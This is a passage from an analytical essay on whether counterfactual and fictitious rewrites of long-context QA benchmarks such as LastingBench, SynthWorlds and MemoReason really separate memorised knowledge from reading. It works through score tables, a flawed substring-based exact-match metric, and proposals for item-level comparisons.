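This reply largely works for a passage that makes London the capital of the USA. The task is clear, and the expected answer, "London", would mislead hardly anyone. A model that answers "Washington D.C." has broken the instruction and should lose the mark. But it may have correctly identified the city the passage names, so the lost mark shows that it failed to follow instructions, not necessarily that it failed to read the passage. If the passage still mentions the Washington Monument, which can easily happen when the replacement is partial, even a reader relying only on the text has some reason to suspect a mistake.

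The drug dose is a harder case. Under the same instruction, the expected answer to the olanzapine question is "300 mg", which is harmless in a benchmark. But the same prompt could come from a nurse who has pasted in a misprinted leaflet, and a model may not be able to tell the difference. Ideally, the model would tell the nurse that the leaflet gives 300 mg, that this is far above the usual maximum, and that someone should check it. Standard exact-match scoring would mark this response wrong and a bare "300 mg" right. Luo and colleagues count the bare answer as a failure and call it silent adoption.

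Answering only "20 mg" is poor in either setting, because it breaks the instruction and hides the discrepancy from the nurse. The instruction justifies marking that answer wrong, but it also makes models more likely to repeat a dangerous figure without comment.

Asking about the document itself would remove most of the difficulty. If the question is "What maximum dose does this document give?", then "300 mg" is both faithful to the document and true. LastingBench leaves the original question unchanged, so the question in the Exeter item is still who the 7th Earl's grandfather is, and only the rest of the prompt can restrict the answer to the passage. Benchmark designers could also add a separate question about whether the document is correct. A model that answered "300 mg" to the first question and "no" to the second would show that it had read the document and recognized that the dose was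 wrong.

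## Contradicting real facts compared with inventing new ones

A model may disregard a counterfactual passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Benchmark designers can avoid this by writing about people and places that don't exist, since the model has learned no facts about them for the passage to contradict. Fictitious replacement adapts an existing passage in this way by swapping its real names, numbers and dates for invented ones.

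### One passage changed in two ways

The table shows the Exeter item in its original form, after a counterfactual rewrite, and after a fictitious replacement with names made up for this example.

| Version | Sentence about the 6th Earl | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish. | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? | John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter |
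| Counterfactual | John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, was the son of Edmund Cecil of Stamford and Anne Cavendish. | Unchanged | Edmund Cecil of Stamford |
| Fictitious | Doran Velling, 6th Earl of Osmere, was the son of Doran Velling, 5th Earl of Osmere, and Petra Halvane. | Who is the paternal grandfather of Doran Velling, 7th Earl of Osmere? | Doran Velling, 5th Earl of Osmere |

The counterfactual sentence is false, so a model that has memorized facts about the 5th Earl of Exeter must answer against them to be scored correct. The fictitious sentence contradicts no real facts, because there has never been an Earl of Osmere. A wrong answer to it therefore can't be justified as a refusal to repeat an error.

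Fictitious replacement is worse than counterfactual replacement at preventing correct guesses. Without the passage, a model can count down from the 7th Earl and answer "Doran Velling, 5th Earl of Osmere", which is an exact match. The same guess fails on the counterfactual version. Changing the numbers in the fictitious version wouldn't help, because they have to stay in sequence for the passage to make sense.

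Inventing new facts also takes more editing. The invented names must replace the real ones in the question and throughout the context, and other details can still identify the real subject. If the passage says that the invented Earls of Osmere live at Burghley House, a model may recognise the Cecils and answer from memory.

### Markers, imaginary documents and invented news

The idea is older than today's language models. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) describes a reading test based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. In one of its examples, a model trained on the Daily Mail would complete the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without reading the article, because the newspaper writes about beating cancer so often. To prevent this, a program replaced every entity in the articles with an abstract marker and reshuffled the markers each time it loaded an item.

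The markers also introduced errors, because another program had to decide which words referred to the same person or thing, and its mistakes became part of the test. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, scored 73.6% and 76.6% on the two halves of the test with fairly simple systems, and believed this was close to the highest score possible. Markers also remove information that a name carries. In an example from *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a marker replaced "Europe" in a question about which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, and the model answered with a made-up placeholder instead of a country. Invented names avoid some of this loss, since "Osmere University" is still recognisably a university.

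Other researchers have invented facts instead of altering real ones. For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), hired writers produced 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events, with 89,770 questions. All 18 models tested did better on TriviaQA, a set of questions about real facts, than on RepLiQA. However, the two sets have different documents and questions, so TriviaQA may just be easier. About a fifth of the RepLiQA questions have no answer in the document, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

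Inventing the content doesn't prevent guessing either, so a benchmark built on invented facts needs a closed-book test as much as one built on real facts. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write fictional news stories and multiple-choice questions about them. GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, answered 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions correctly without seeing any of the articles, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four options. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions and suspect that text written by one language model is partly predictable to another. On questions about the time between two events, however, GPT-4 Turbo scored 24.4%, no better than chance.

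### SynthWorlds: the same facts under two sets of names

To find out what familiarity contributes, researchers need two versions of the same test, one with real names and one with invented ones. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) builds such a pair automatically from Wikidata, a database also used to build 2WikiMultihopQA.

Gu and colleagues started with a graph of facts. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as "Ryan Reynolds → born in → Vancouver", and facts that share a person or place connect to each other. They extracted a densely connected part of the graph and renamed everything in it that had a proper name. People received new personal names, cities received new city names, and names that depended on each other stayed consistent. Ryan Reynolds became Derek Veylan. Vancouver became Metronis, so George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis.

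They moved all dates by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. They left out most other numbers, because a height of 8,848 metres identifies Everest even if the mountain is renamed.

GPT-5-mini then wrote a page about each subject from the renamed facts. Starting with the invented names stopped it from adding memorized facts. A page about Austria might have mentioned Vienna, but the model had no information about an invented country beyond the facts it was given. It then put the real names back to produce the second version. Gu and colleagues also asked it to identify the real subject of each invented page, and discarded the pages where it succeeded.

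This produced two parallel collections of text, with 6,290 pages each and nearly identical sentences. The 1,200 multi-hop questions also come in pairs. For example, one question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the other asks the same about Derek Veylan. Building everything cost $372 in model fees.

The human checks were encouraging but small. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the pages and found no inconsistencies, and a third was satisfied with all 30 question pairs in a sample. With only 30 pairs checked, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 10%. One of the published sample questions with real names is about when someone began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that nobody changed back.

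Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = P(real) − P(invented)

where P is a model's score on each version. A positive gap means that the model does better with real names. The table gives average token F1, out of 100, without any documents and with ten documents, of which two to four contain the facts needed and the rest are distractors. The two gpt-oss models are open-weight models from OpenAI.

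| Model | Closed-book, real | Closed-book, invented | Gap | With documents, real | With documents, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 | 1.6 | 15.5 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |

In the closed-book setting, models scored about 20 points from memory on the real questions and almost nothing on the invented ones, as fictitious replacement should produce.

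When given documents, GPT-5-mini did about equally well on both versions, and the other three models did clearly better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model knows about real people can distract it from the text. If this is right, removing familiar names makes a reading test slightly easier.

Invented names did lower scores when models had to find the documents themselves. With a single search, every model in the table scored at least 20 points lower on the invented version, partly because the top five search results included about 56% of the needed documents in the real corpus but only 45% in the invented one. This matters for search systems, but not for benchmarks such as those in LongBench, which supply the text.

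### MemoReason: invented names in Wikipedia articles

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) started from existing text instead. They took 100 documents, mostly the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and turned each into a template by labelling every name, number and date that could change. Filling the labels with invented values produces a new document with the same sentences and questions.

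The values can't be random, because the document has to stay coherent. Each template therefore comes with replacement rules:

- If the text says "among the 10 selected players", the new number must be at least two.
- If it reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new total must equal the sum of the two new parts.
- Dates must stay in their original order, and numbers within a sensible range, so that nobody lives to be 800.

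A solver picks numbers and dates that satisfy the rules. The names come from Claude Opus 4.6. Tighidet and colleagues checked that these names didn't appear on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. They also toned down descriptions that would identify the real subject, such as "the greatest sprinter".

Each document has 12 questions, which makes 1,200 factual tasks, and ten invented versions of each document add 12,000 fictitious ones. The questions cover simple lookup, arithmetic, dates, and other kinds of inference. For each type, the answer to one question changes with the replacements, the answer to another stays the same, and a third question can't be answered from the document.

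Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed human correction. The process took about 200 hours, or two hours per document, and a later audit still found 15 faulty questions. LastingBench's error rate could be lower because rewriting a few sentences is a simpler task, although it relied on older models.

All nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed, with drops of 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Scores usually fell most on inference questions, by 15.7 points for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model. When the answers to reasoning questions stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse.

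The average over all questions hides much of this. The overall accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Its share of wrong answers therefore rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase despite the small drop in accuracy.

### Do the failures come from memory?

If models were skipping the document and answering from memory, their wrong answers on the fictitious versions should often match the original answers. For example, if two events are 12 years apart in the real article and 9 in the invented version, a model that answers "12" may have remembered the real interval. Tighidet and colleagues' shortcut rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gives the original answer, and on reasoning questions it was only 1.0% to 3.2%.

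These figures appear to be averages over questions rather than shares of all failures. Tighidet and colleagues describe this method for a follow-up experiment, where they calculate the share separately for each question, count any question the model never failed as zero, and then average. In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a shortcut rate of 1.0% on lookup questions with only 41 failures. If the rate were a share of all failures, a single original answer would already make it 2.4%.

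The zeros can make the shortcut rate much lower than the real share of failures that give the original answer. On the 300 reasoning questions whose answers change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers and had a shortcut rate of 2.0%. Depending on how the failures were spread over the questions, between about 6 and about 60 of them could be original answers, or 2% to 18%. Even at 18%, most failures would have some other cause.

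We would also expect a low rate once the real names are gone, since nothing in the document would cue the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues tested this by keeping the names and changing only the numbers and dates. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 3.2% for the four models they tried.

But memory could also explain the drop without showing up in the shortcut rate. A model that misreads the real article may still answer correctly from memory. With invented names it can't, and the same misreading leads to a new wrong answer instead of the original answer. The fictitious score would then better measure how well the model reads, and the factual score would be inflated. Closed-book scores on the 1,200 factual questions would show how often memory could have helped, but Tighidet and colleagues don't report any.

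For OLMo 3 7B Think, a version of the model that reasons before answering, drops were not larger on documents with names that appeared more often in the training data (correlation −0.10, which could easily be chance). This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because nearly all the documents are about famous subjects and the model may know most of them well.

### Documents that are half real and half invented

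A counterfactually rewritten passage mixes real and false facts, unlike an untouched article or a fully invented one. Tighidet and colleagues tested a similar mixture by replacing from 10% to 90% of the entities in each document, chosen at random.

Accuracy fell as the share of entities replaced with invented ones rose towards half, and six of the seven models scored lowest somewhere between 50% and 80%. Accuracy then recovered slightly when all the entities were replaced, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 91.88% at 80% replacement and 92.30% at full replacement. A plausible reason is that partly replaced documents contain both unfamiliar names and familiar ones for which the document conflicts with the model's memory.

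The recoveries were only 0.42 to 0.87 points, however, and Tighidet and colleagues say they haven't shown them to be statistically significant. The seventh model's score barely changed. There is firmer evidence that a half-invented document lowers a model's accuracy about as much as a fully invented one.

This is hard to translate into an effect on LastingBench. Its rewrites change only a few words in a context of several thousand, far below 10% of the entities. But they always change the fact the question asks about. Random replacement often leaves that fact alone, so the average understates the effect on questions where the conflict matters. MemoReason also replaces an entity at every mention and checks the result against the rules. LastingBench does neither, so its rewritten contexts can also contradict themselves.

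### Why the two studies disagree

When models were given the text, invented names made no difference or improved performance in SynthWorlds, but reduced it in MemoReason. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because both studies tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and got opposite results.

| | SynthWorlds | MemoReason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pages that GPT-5-mini wrote from Wikidata facts | Mostly openings of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects |
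| Supplied with each question | Ten documents | One document |
| Questions | Two to four linked lookups | Lookup, arithmetic, dates and inference |
| Dates and other numbers | Dates all moved by 39 years, most other numbers left out | Replaced individually, within the rules |
| Scoring | Token F1 | Exact match, then a language model as judge |
| Instruction on outside knowledge | None | Don't use it |
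| gpt-oss-20b, change with invented names | +10.3 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, change with invented names | +9.2 | −3.4 |

The types of question explain little of the difference. MemoReason includes arithmetic, which SynthWorlds doesn't, but the two gpt-oss models also lost 7.0 and 7.8 points on MemoReason's simple lookup questions when the answer changed. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain it either. SynthWorlds let models write out their reasoning, while MemoReason ran the gpt-oss models at low effort. But raising the effort for gpt-oss-20b, if anything, widened its gap, from 3.1 points to about 4.4.

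Replaced numbers may account for some of the effect. On questions with unchanged answers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates were replaced, and 1.7 points, which could be chance, when only the names were. But OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points from new names and almost nothing from new numbers. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) also found an effect of names alone, after renaming the characters in 170 dialogue scenes and leaving the dialogue as it was. On multiple-choice questions about the scenes, four of the five models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, while the fifth kept its accuracy.

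SynthWorlds' scoring could have favoured invented names. Real people often have several names, and a model may have learned all of them. If the expected answer is "William I, German Emperor" and the model writes "Wilhelm I", only one word matches and token F1 is 0.33. An invented emperor has only the name that appears in the documents, so the model will probably copy it exactly. MemoReason's judge would accept either form, which removes this penalty.

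Some of the real questions also have more than one true answer. One sample question in SynthWorlds is when the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The expected answer is 1971, but the screenwriter, Harlan Ellison, had already won that award in 1968. A model answering from memory could give 1968 and score zero, especially as the prompt has no instruction to rely only on the documents. The model has no memorized facts about the awards of Ellison's invented counterpart, so it has no reason to give any year except the one in the text.

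The documents used in MemoReason probably made the real-name versions easier for models. Models have probably seen the opening of a famous Wikipedia article many times in training, in nearly the same words, and what they remember will usually agree with it. The real-name pages in SynthWorlds describe familiar people, but GPT-5-mini had only just written them, so their wording was new to every model.

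The two results may therefore be compatible. Memory should help when it matches the text and the expected answer, as it mostly does in MemoReason's factual documents, and hinder when it differs from them, as it sometimes does in SynthWorlds. This is still a guess, but researchers could test much of it with little effort. They could score the existing SynthWorlds answers with a judge like MemoReason's, then run the models again with an instruction to use only the documents. If the advantage of invented names disappeared, the scoring and the prompt had caused it. For MemoReason, they could reword the 100 factual documents without changing any facts. If scores on the reworded versions fell towards the fictitious ones, the models had relied partly on familiar wording.

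## What a lower score on the rewritten benchmark shows

SynthWorlds and MemoReason compare scores on real and invented material, while LastingBench compares scores on the original items and on versions rewritten to contradict the facts. Fang and colleagues tested eleven models on both, and most scored lower on the rewritten versions, one by 30 points. They conclude that memory had inflated the original scores and that the revised benchmark gives "a more trustworthy assessment" of how well models reason over long texts. But scores would also fall if the rewriting had spoiled some of the questions.

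### The scores before and after

The table gives exact-match scores on the original and revised versions of each dataset.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA-en |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.72 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.72 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.29 | 0.34 → 0.30 |
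| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.36 |
| Phi-4 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.34 → 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| Mean of all eleven | 0.62 → 0.41 | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

Every model's score fell on HotpotQA, by 21 points on average. On MuSiQue, five models' scores fell, five rose and one stayed level. Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 0.23 to 0.33 is slightly more than chance would usually produce with 200 questions, and removing remembered answers can't explain a higher score.

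These figures understate the drop on the rewritten items, because Fang and colleagues rewrote only 71% of HotpotQA. If DeepSeek-V3 did equally well on the other 29% both times, it lost about 42 points on the rewritten items. The unchanged items are probably easy to read, since DeepSeek-R1 had to pass the leakage tests on them. If DeepSeek-V3 got 90% of them right, its accuracy on the rewritten items fell from about 65% to 22%, low enough to raise doubts about the items themselves.

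Fang and colleagues point out that the scores of Claude 3 Haiku and the Qwen3 models fell especially far, and suggest that newer models are more likely to have trained on these datasets. That may be true of Qwen3, but Claude 3 Haiku is the oldest of the eleven models.

### Why a score might fall

There are at least five possible causes, and more than one may apply to the same model.

| Cause | What happens on an item | What would identify it |
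|---|---|---|
| Memory no longer helps | The model used to answer from memory and can't find the new answer in the text | The losses are on questions the model can answer closed-book, and they remain when the question asks what the passage states |
| Reluctance to accept a false text | The model finds the replacement answer but rejects it | The model gives the original answer, but switches to the replacement when asked what the passage states |
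| Defective rewrite | The context supports two answers, or none | Careful human readers fail too |
| Changed difficulty | The replacement answer is harder or easier to find than the original was | People can still answer, but models that never knew the original answer also lose or gain points |
| Unfamiliar content | The model handles new facts less well than ones it has seen before | A fictitious version, which contradicts nothing, produces the same fall |

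Fang and colleagues report only totals, which provide some evidence about these causes but can't separate them. On HotpotQA, models with higher closed-book scores tended to have larger drops (a correlation of 0.75 across the nine models with both figures). The correlation was 0.79 on MuSiQue but only 0.10 on 2WikiMultihopQA. We would expect the two high correlations if the losses came from remembered answers. However, models that know more also tended to start with higher scores, so they had more to lose if some items became unanswerable.

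Unfamiliar content probably explains only a small part of the drop. LastingBench changes a few sentences in a context of thousands of words. Even when Tighidet and colleagues replaced every name, number and date, each model's average score on reasoning questions fell by less than ten points. Gu and colleagues found that invented names did put models at a disadvantage when the models had to search for documents, but LastingBench gives them the text.

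### Memory plus reading

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from the LastingBench paper, gives an idea of how large a fall the loss of memory could cause. Suppose a model answers a share m of the questions from memory. It reads the passage for the rest and gets a share r of those right. Its score on the original benchmark is then

S = m + (1 − m)r

If rewriting makes every remembered answer useless, the model has to read every passage, and its new score should be r. The closed-book score estimates m.

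GPT-4o scored 0.41 closed-book on HotpotQA and 0.69 with the original context. If the context didn't change the answers it already had right, its score r on the remaining questions satisfies 0.69 = 0.41 + 0.59r, so r = 0.47. It scored 0.45 on the revised benchmark. Qwen3-8B scored 0.27 closed-book on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.83 with the context, which gives r = 0.77, but it scored only 0.57 on the revised benchmark.

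GPT-4o's close match is partly luck. The estimate of r comes from the 118 or so questions that it couldn't answer closed-book, so it has a margin of about nine points either way. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The closed-book score measures memory. In fact it includes lucky guesses, and a model that can only guess an answer will probably still read the passage when it has one.
- The model reads equally well whether or not it knows the answer. But questions about well-known subjects may also be easier to read.
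- The model accepts the rewritten passage, even when it knows better.
- The rewriting covers every item and leaves the difficulty unchanged.

The last assumption is certainly wrong, because 29% of the HotpotQA items were unchanged. If GPT-4o's memorized answers were spread evenly over the changed and unchanged items, memorization would still help on some of them, and its expected score would be 0.54. Its actual score was nine points lower. The correct expected score is probably between 0.47 and 0.54, because the leakage tests selected items that DeepSeek-R1 could answer from memory, and the two models have likely memorized many of the same facts.

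We can also drop the assumption that models accept the passage. A model that always kept to its remembered answers would lose all of m and score S − m. For GPT-4o, S − m is 0.28, so a similar model could score anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47, depending on how often it followed the passage. For Qwen3-8B the range is 0.56 to 0.77, and its actual score of 0.57 is almost at the bottom. Taken literally, this means that Qwen3-8B hardly ever gave up a remembered answer. That is hard to believe, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3 models nearly always adopted a false answer from a coherent passage, although the passages in that study were much shorter.

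The next table shows the calculation for all nine models with closed-book scores. The prediction, r, is the score a model would get if it always followed the text.

| Dataset | Mean predicted score | Mean actual score | Furthest below prediction | Furthest above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.41 | DeepSeek-V3, by 12 points | None |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.55 | 0.54 | Qwen3-32B, by 23 points | Phi-4, by 17 points |
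| MuSiQue | 0.27 | 0.34 | DeepSeek-V3, by 7 points | Qwen2.5-7B, by 18 points |

On HotpotQA, all nine scores lie between S − m and r, so memory could account for the whole drop. This doesn't prove that it did, because defects in one in eight of the rewritten items could produce much the same shortfall from the predictions.

The misses say more. On MuSiQue, eight of the nine models did better than r, which neither lost memory nor reluctance can explain. The rewriting seems to have made the questions easier overall, perhaps because some rewrites put two steps into one sentence. GPT-4o fell from 0.51 to 0.39 on this dataset, but the calculation predicts 0.33, so its fall may combine a larger loss of remembered answers with a gain from easier questions. (The eight results are not independent, since all the models answered the same questions.)

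On 2WikiMultihopQA, the predictions are almost exactly right on average, but many are badly wrong individually. Defective rewrites can't easily explain why Qwen3-8B's score was 20 points off its predicted value, because GPT-4o's score on the same rewrites was only two points off. Qwen3-8B may have memorized more answers than the closed-book test can detect. If the familiar question and passage together trigger recall of an answer, changing either would prevent the recall. This would fit its scores of 0.50 on the reworded questions and 0.57 on the rewritten passages. It would have to recall about 60% of the answers in this way, since 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.57 is roughly 0.83.

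Another possible explanation is an error in the reported scores. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have identical scores on the original questions, 0.83 on exact match and 0.76 on F1. This may be a coincidence, but if someone copied a result into the wrong row or ran the original questions with different settings, the drops after rewording and after rewriting would both be wrong, because both are measured from that 0.83. Running the original questions again would show whether the scores are correct.

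### A looser exact match

Another warning sign in Fang and colleagues' results is that exact match is higher than F1 in 43 of the 88 pairs of scores in their main table, which the standard definitions don't allow. Their detection script shows how this can happen. Its scoring function removes capitals, punctuation and articles, as usual, but then gives full marks if either the model's answer or the correct answer contains the other. The script that evaluates the revised benchmark probably uses the same function, since the original scores in the two experiments are almost all identical.

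This rule fixes one problem with strict matching. "Edmund Cecil" now counts as correct when the answer key has "Edmund Cecil of Stamford". But it creates others:

- "John" is a correct answer to the original Exeter question, because it is part of "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter".
- "Either Einstein or Lincoln" is correct whichever of them was born first.
- "I don't know" is correct when the answer is "no", because the letters "no" appear in "know".
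- An empty answer is always correct, because Python treats an empty piece of text as part of every other.

The third of these also affects the contradictory-question test, where Fang and colleagues allowed models to say "I don't know". If the original answer was "no", a model that declined to answer would count as having repeated that answer from memory.

Rewritten benchmarks are most awkward to score when a model names both the original and the replacement answer. "Edmund Cecil of Stamford, though historically it was the 5th Earl" gets full marks for the replacement answer. That may be fair if the model has detected the conflict, but a model that lists every possible earl also gets full marks.

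A length limit has the opposite effect. The detection script and one of the example evaluation commands in Fang and colleagues' README both stop each response after 30 tokens. A response that starts by restating the question, or by objecting that the passage looks wrong, may be cut off before it reaches the answer. This might be why Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.11 on the original MuSiQue questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.29.

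### Which model reads best

The scoring rule matters most when we use the revised benchmark to rank models. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest exact-match score of the eleven models on the revised HotpotQA, 0.48 against GPT-4o's 0.45, after coming tenth on the original. On F1 it is still tenth, with 0.26 against GPT-4o's 0.47. Similarly, on the revised 2WikiMultihopQA, Phi-4 has the highest exact match (0.60) and the lowest F1 (0.23). Both models probably write long answers, which can still count as correct under the loose exact-match rule but have a lower F1 because of the extra words.

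The results therefore don't show that Llama-3.1-8B reads better than GPT-4o when neither can answer from memory. Its three-point lead is also well within the margin of error. On F1, the same seven models rank in the top seven on HotpotQA before and after the rewriting.

Those seven models also scored much closer together on the revised version of MuSiQue. Their exact-match scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.57 on the original questions and from 0.33 to 0.41 on the revised ones, as the strongest models fell and the weakest rose. Removing differences in memory would narrow the range, but that probably isn't the main reason here, because DeepSeek-V3 scored only eight points higher than Qwen2.5-7B closed-book, which is far too little to explain its 34-point lead on the original questions.

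More likely, the rewriting made some questions so easy that nearly every model gets them right, and others so confused that hardly any does. The revised benchmark would then be worse at distinguishing models that read well from those that read poorly, even though its average difficulty had barely changed. This would be simple to check by seeing whether all the models succeed and fail on the same items.

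### CofCA and the problem of different questions

An earlier benchmark shows how easily other differences can be mistaken for an effect of memory. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names, noun phrases and adjectives in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated each passage into Chinese and back to change its wording. The model wrote three new questions for each passage, one each with two, three and four steps, and human reviewers checked the results. Although the paper's title calls the benchmark counterfactual, much of it is closer to fictitious replacement. In one example, the film director Elliott Lester becomes Marvin Kellaway.

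For comparison, Wu, Yang and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4's exact-match score was 69.9% on the HotpotQA questions and 53.1% on the two-step questions in CofCA. They see the gap as evidence that contamination had inflated scores on the Wikipedia datasets.

Tighidet and colleagues object that the two sets have different passages and questions, so the new ones may be harder, which could explain the entire gap. CofCA's results support this objection. GPT-4's scores on the three sets of real questions range from 57.3% to 69.9%, a difference of almost 13 points without any rewriting. Its score on the two-step CofCA questions is only about four points below its score on MuSiQue.

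Wu, Yang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they rewrote 300 passages from HotpotQA itself. The table compares exact-match scores at each stage with the gap in the main experiment.

| Model | Original passages | After replacing words | After translating there and back | Total fall | Gap between HotpotQA and two-step CofCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
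| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 7.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 6.6 | 18.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.3 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| Bing Chat | 61.7 | 53.8 | 52.0 | 9.8 | 26.2 |

The gap shrinks by more than half for every model except o1-preview when the comparison starts from the same passages. The remaining drop may not be entirely due to memory, because the questions may have changed along with the passages. Every model lost another two or three points after the translation step, which should not change the facts. To find out whether translation alone makes passages harder, the researchers would need to also translate the original HotpotQA passages without replacing anything.

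The published examples suggest that rewriting made the text harder. One passage is about Radio City, an Indian radio station that started in Bengaluru in 2001. In the rewrite it becomes Permission, "Africa's second public FM radio station", which launched in 2002 but "first launched" in one of its cities in 2008, after it had already started in others. It also broadcasts in a place called Hindu. GPT-4 graded a sample of the finished items and marked 6% to 8% as having answers that didn't follow from the passage, even after the human review.

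Unlike LastingBench, CofCA includes a separate question for each step, so it can show whether a model that got the final answer right also got the steps right. GPT-3.5 answered 31% of the two-step questions correctly, but in more than half of those cases it got at least one step wrong. It could hardly have remembered the answers, since the people in the questions are invented. It may have found a shortcut in the text, or the strict scoring may have rejected good answers to the steps, such as "4 August 2002" where the key has "2002". If the model did use shortcuts, a score can overstate multi-step reasoning even when memory plays no part.

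### What a sound comparison needs

LastingBench avoids CofCA's main problem because it keeps each question and most of its context, which gives every revised item an original to compare it with. Fang and colleagues have released both versions, according to their README, so researchers can do most of a sound comparison without building anything new.

The first step is to report results item by item. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.39 closed-book on HotpotQA, which is about 78 of the 200 questions, and it answered a net 60 fewer questions correctly after the rewriting. If nearly all of the losses are among those 78, memory is involved. If it lost the same proportion of the other questions, defective or harder rewrites are a better explanation. In a related comparison, Tighidet and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail the fictitious version of a task after passing the real one than the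 other way round, which the averages alone wouldn't reveal.

It would also help to test several rewrites of each item, as MemoReason does with ten fictitious versions of every document. A model that fails only one rewrite out of five was probably given a bad rewrite, but one that fails all five has trouble with the question. LastingBench already generates more than one candidate rewrite for each passage but keeps only one.

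People need to check the rewrites, and they should answer both versions of each item for comparison. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, human readers did worse on the altered passages even though they weren't relying on memory. Checking a random sample of 100 of LastingBench's rewrites would be enough to estimate the share of defective ones to within about ten percentage points.

Checking a benchmark's structure can catch some changes in difficulty that readers overlook. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) treats the facts behind a benchmark as a graph and counts its nodes and links before and after rewriting. Its method, SeedRG, changed these counts by less than 5%, while asking a model directly for new items changed the number of links by up to 38%. Similar totals don't guarantee that each question still takes the same number of steps, but a large change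 would clearly indicate a problem.

The most useful missing figure is the number of wrong answers that match the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues found very few such answers in MemoReason, where models had no familiar names to prompt them. LastingBench leaves the real names in the question, so the number could be much higher. If half of GPT-4o's errors on the revised HotpotQA were original answers, memory would clearly still be influencing its responses, whereas if hardly any were, the lower score would need a different explanation. Someone would also need to search the contexts for surviving mentions of the original answer, because a model that gives it may have read it there. Asking models what the passage states would then help separate those that rejected the new answer from those that never found it.

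The scoring should tell the two answers apart but accept different forms of the same name. Tighidet and colleagues use exact match first, then have a language model judge the remaining answers. The judge agreed with a human annotator on all 200 answers they checked. For a rewritten benchmark, the judge would also need a rule for responses that give both answers.

Finally, each change in score needs a confidence interval, and Fang and colleagues give none. Tighidet and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling whole documents, because the 12 questions about one document tend to succeed or fail together. For LastingBench, resampling the pairs of original and revised items would be enough. If DeepSeek-V3 lost 70 HotpotQA questions and gained 10, its 30-point fall would have a margin of error of about eight points, so its score would clearly have fallen. If Phi-4 lost 20 questions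 and gained 14 on 2WikiMultihopQA, its three-point fall would have a margin of about six points, and the rewriting may have made no difference to its score.

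## Whether a rewritten benchmark stays protected

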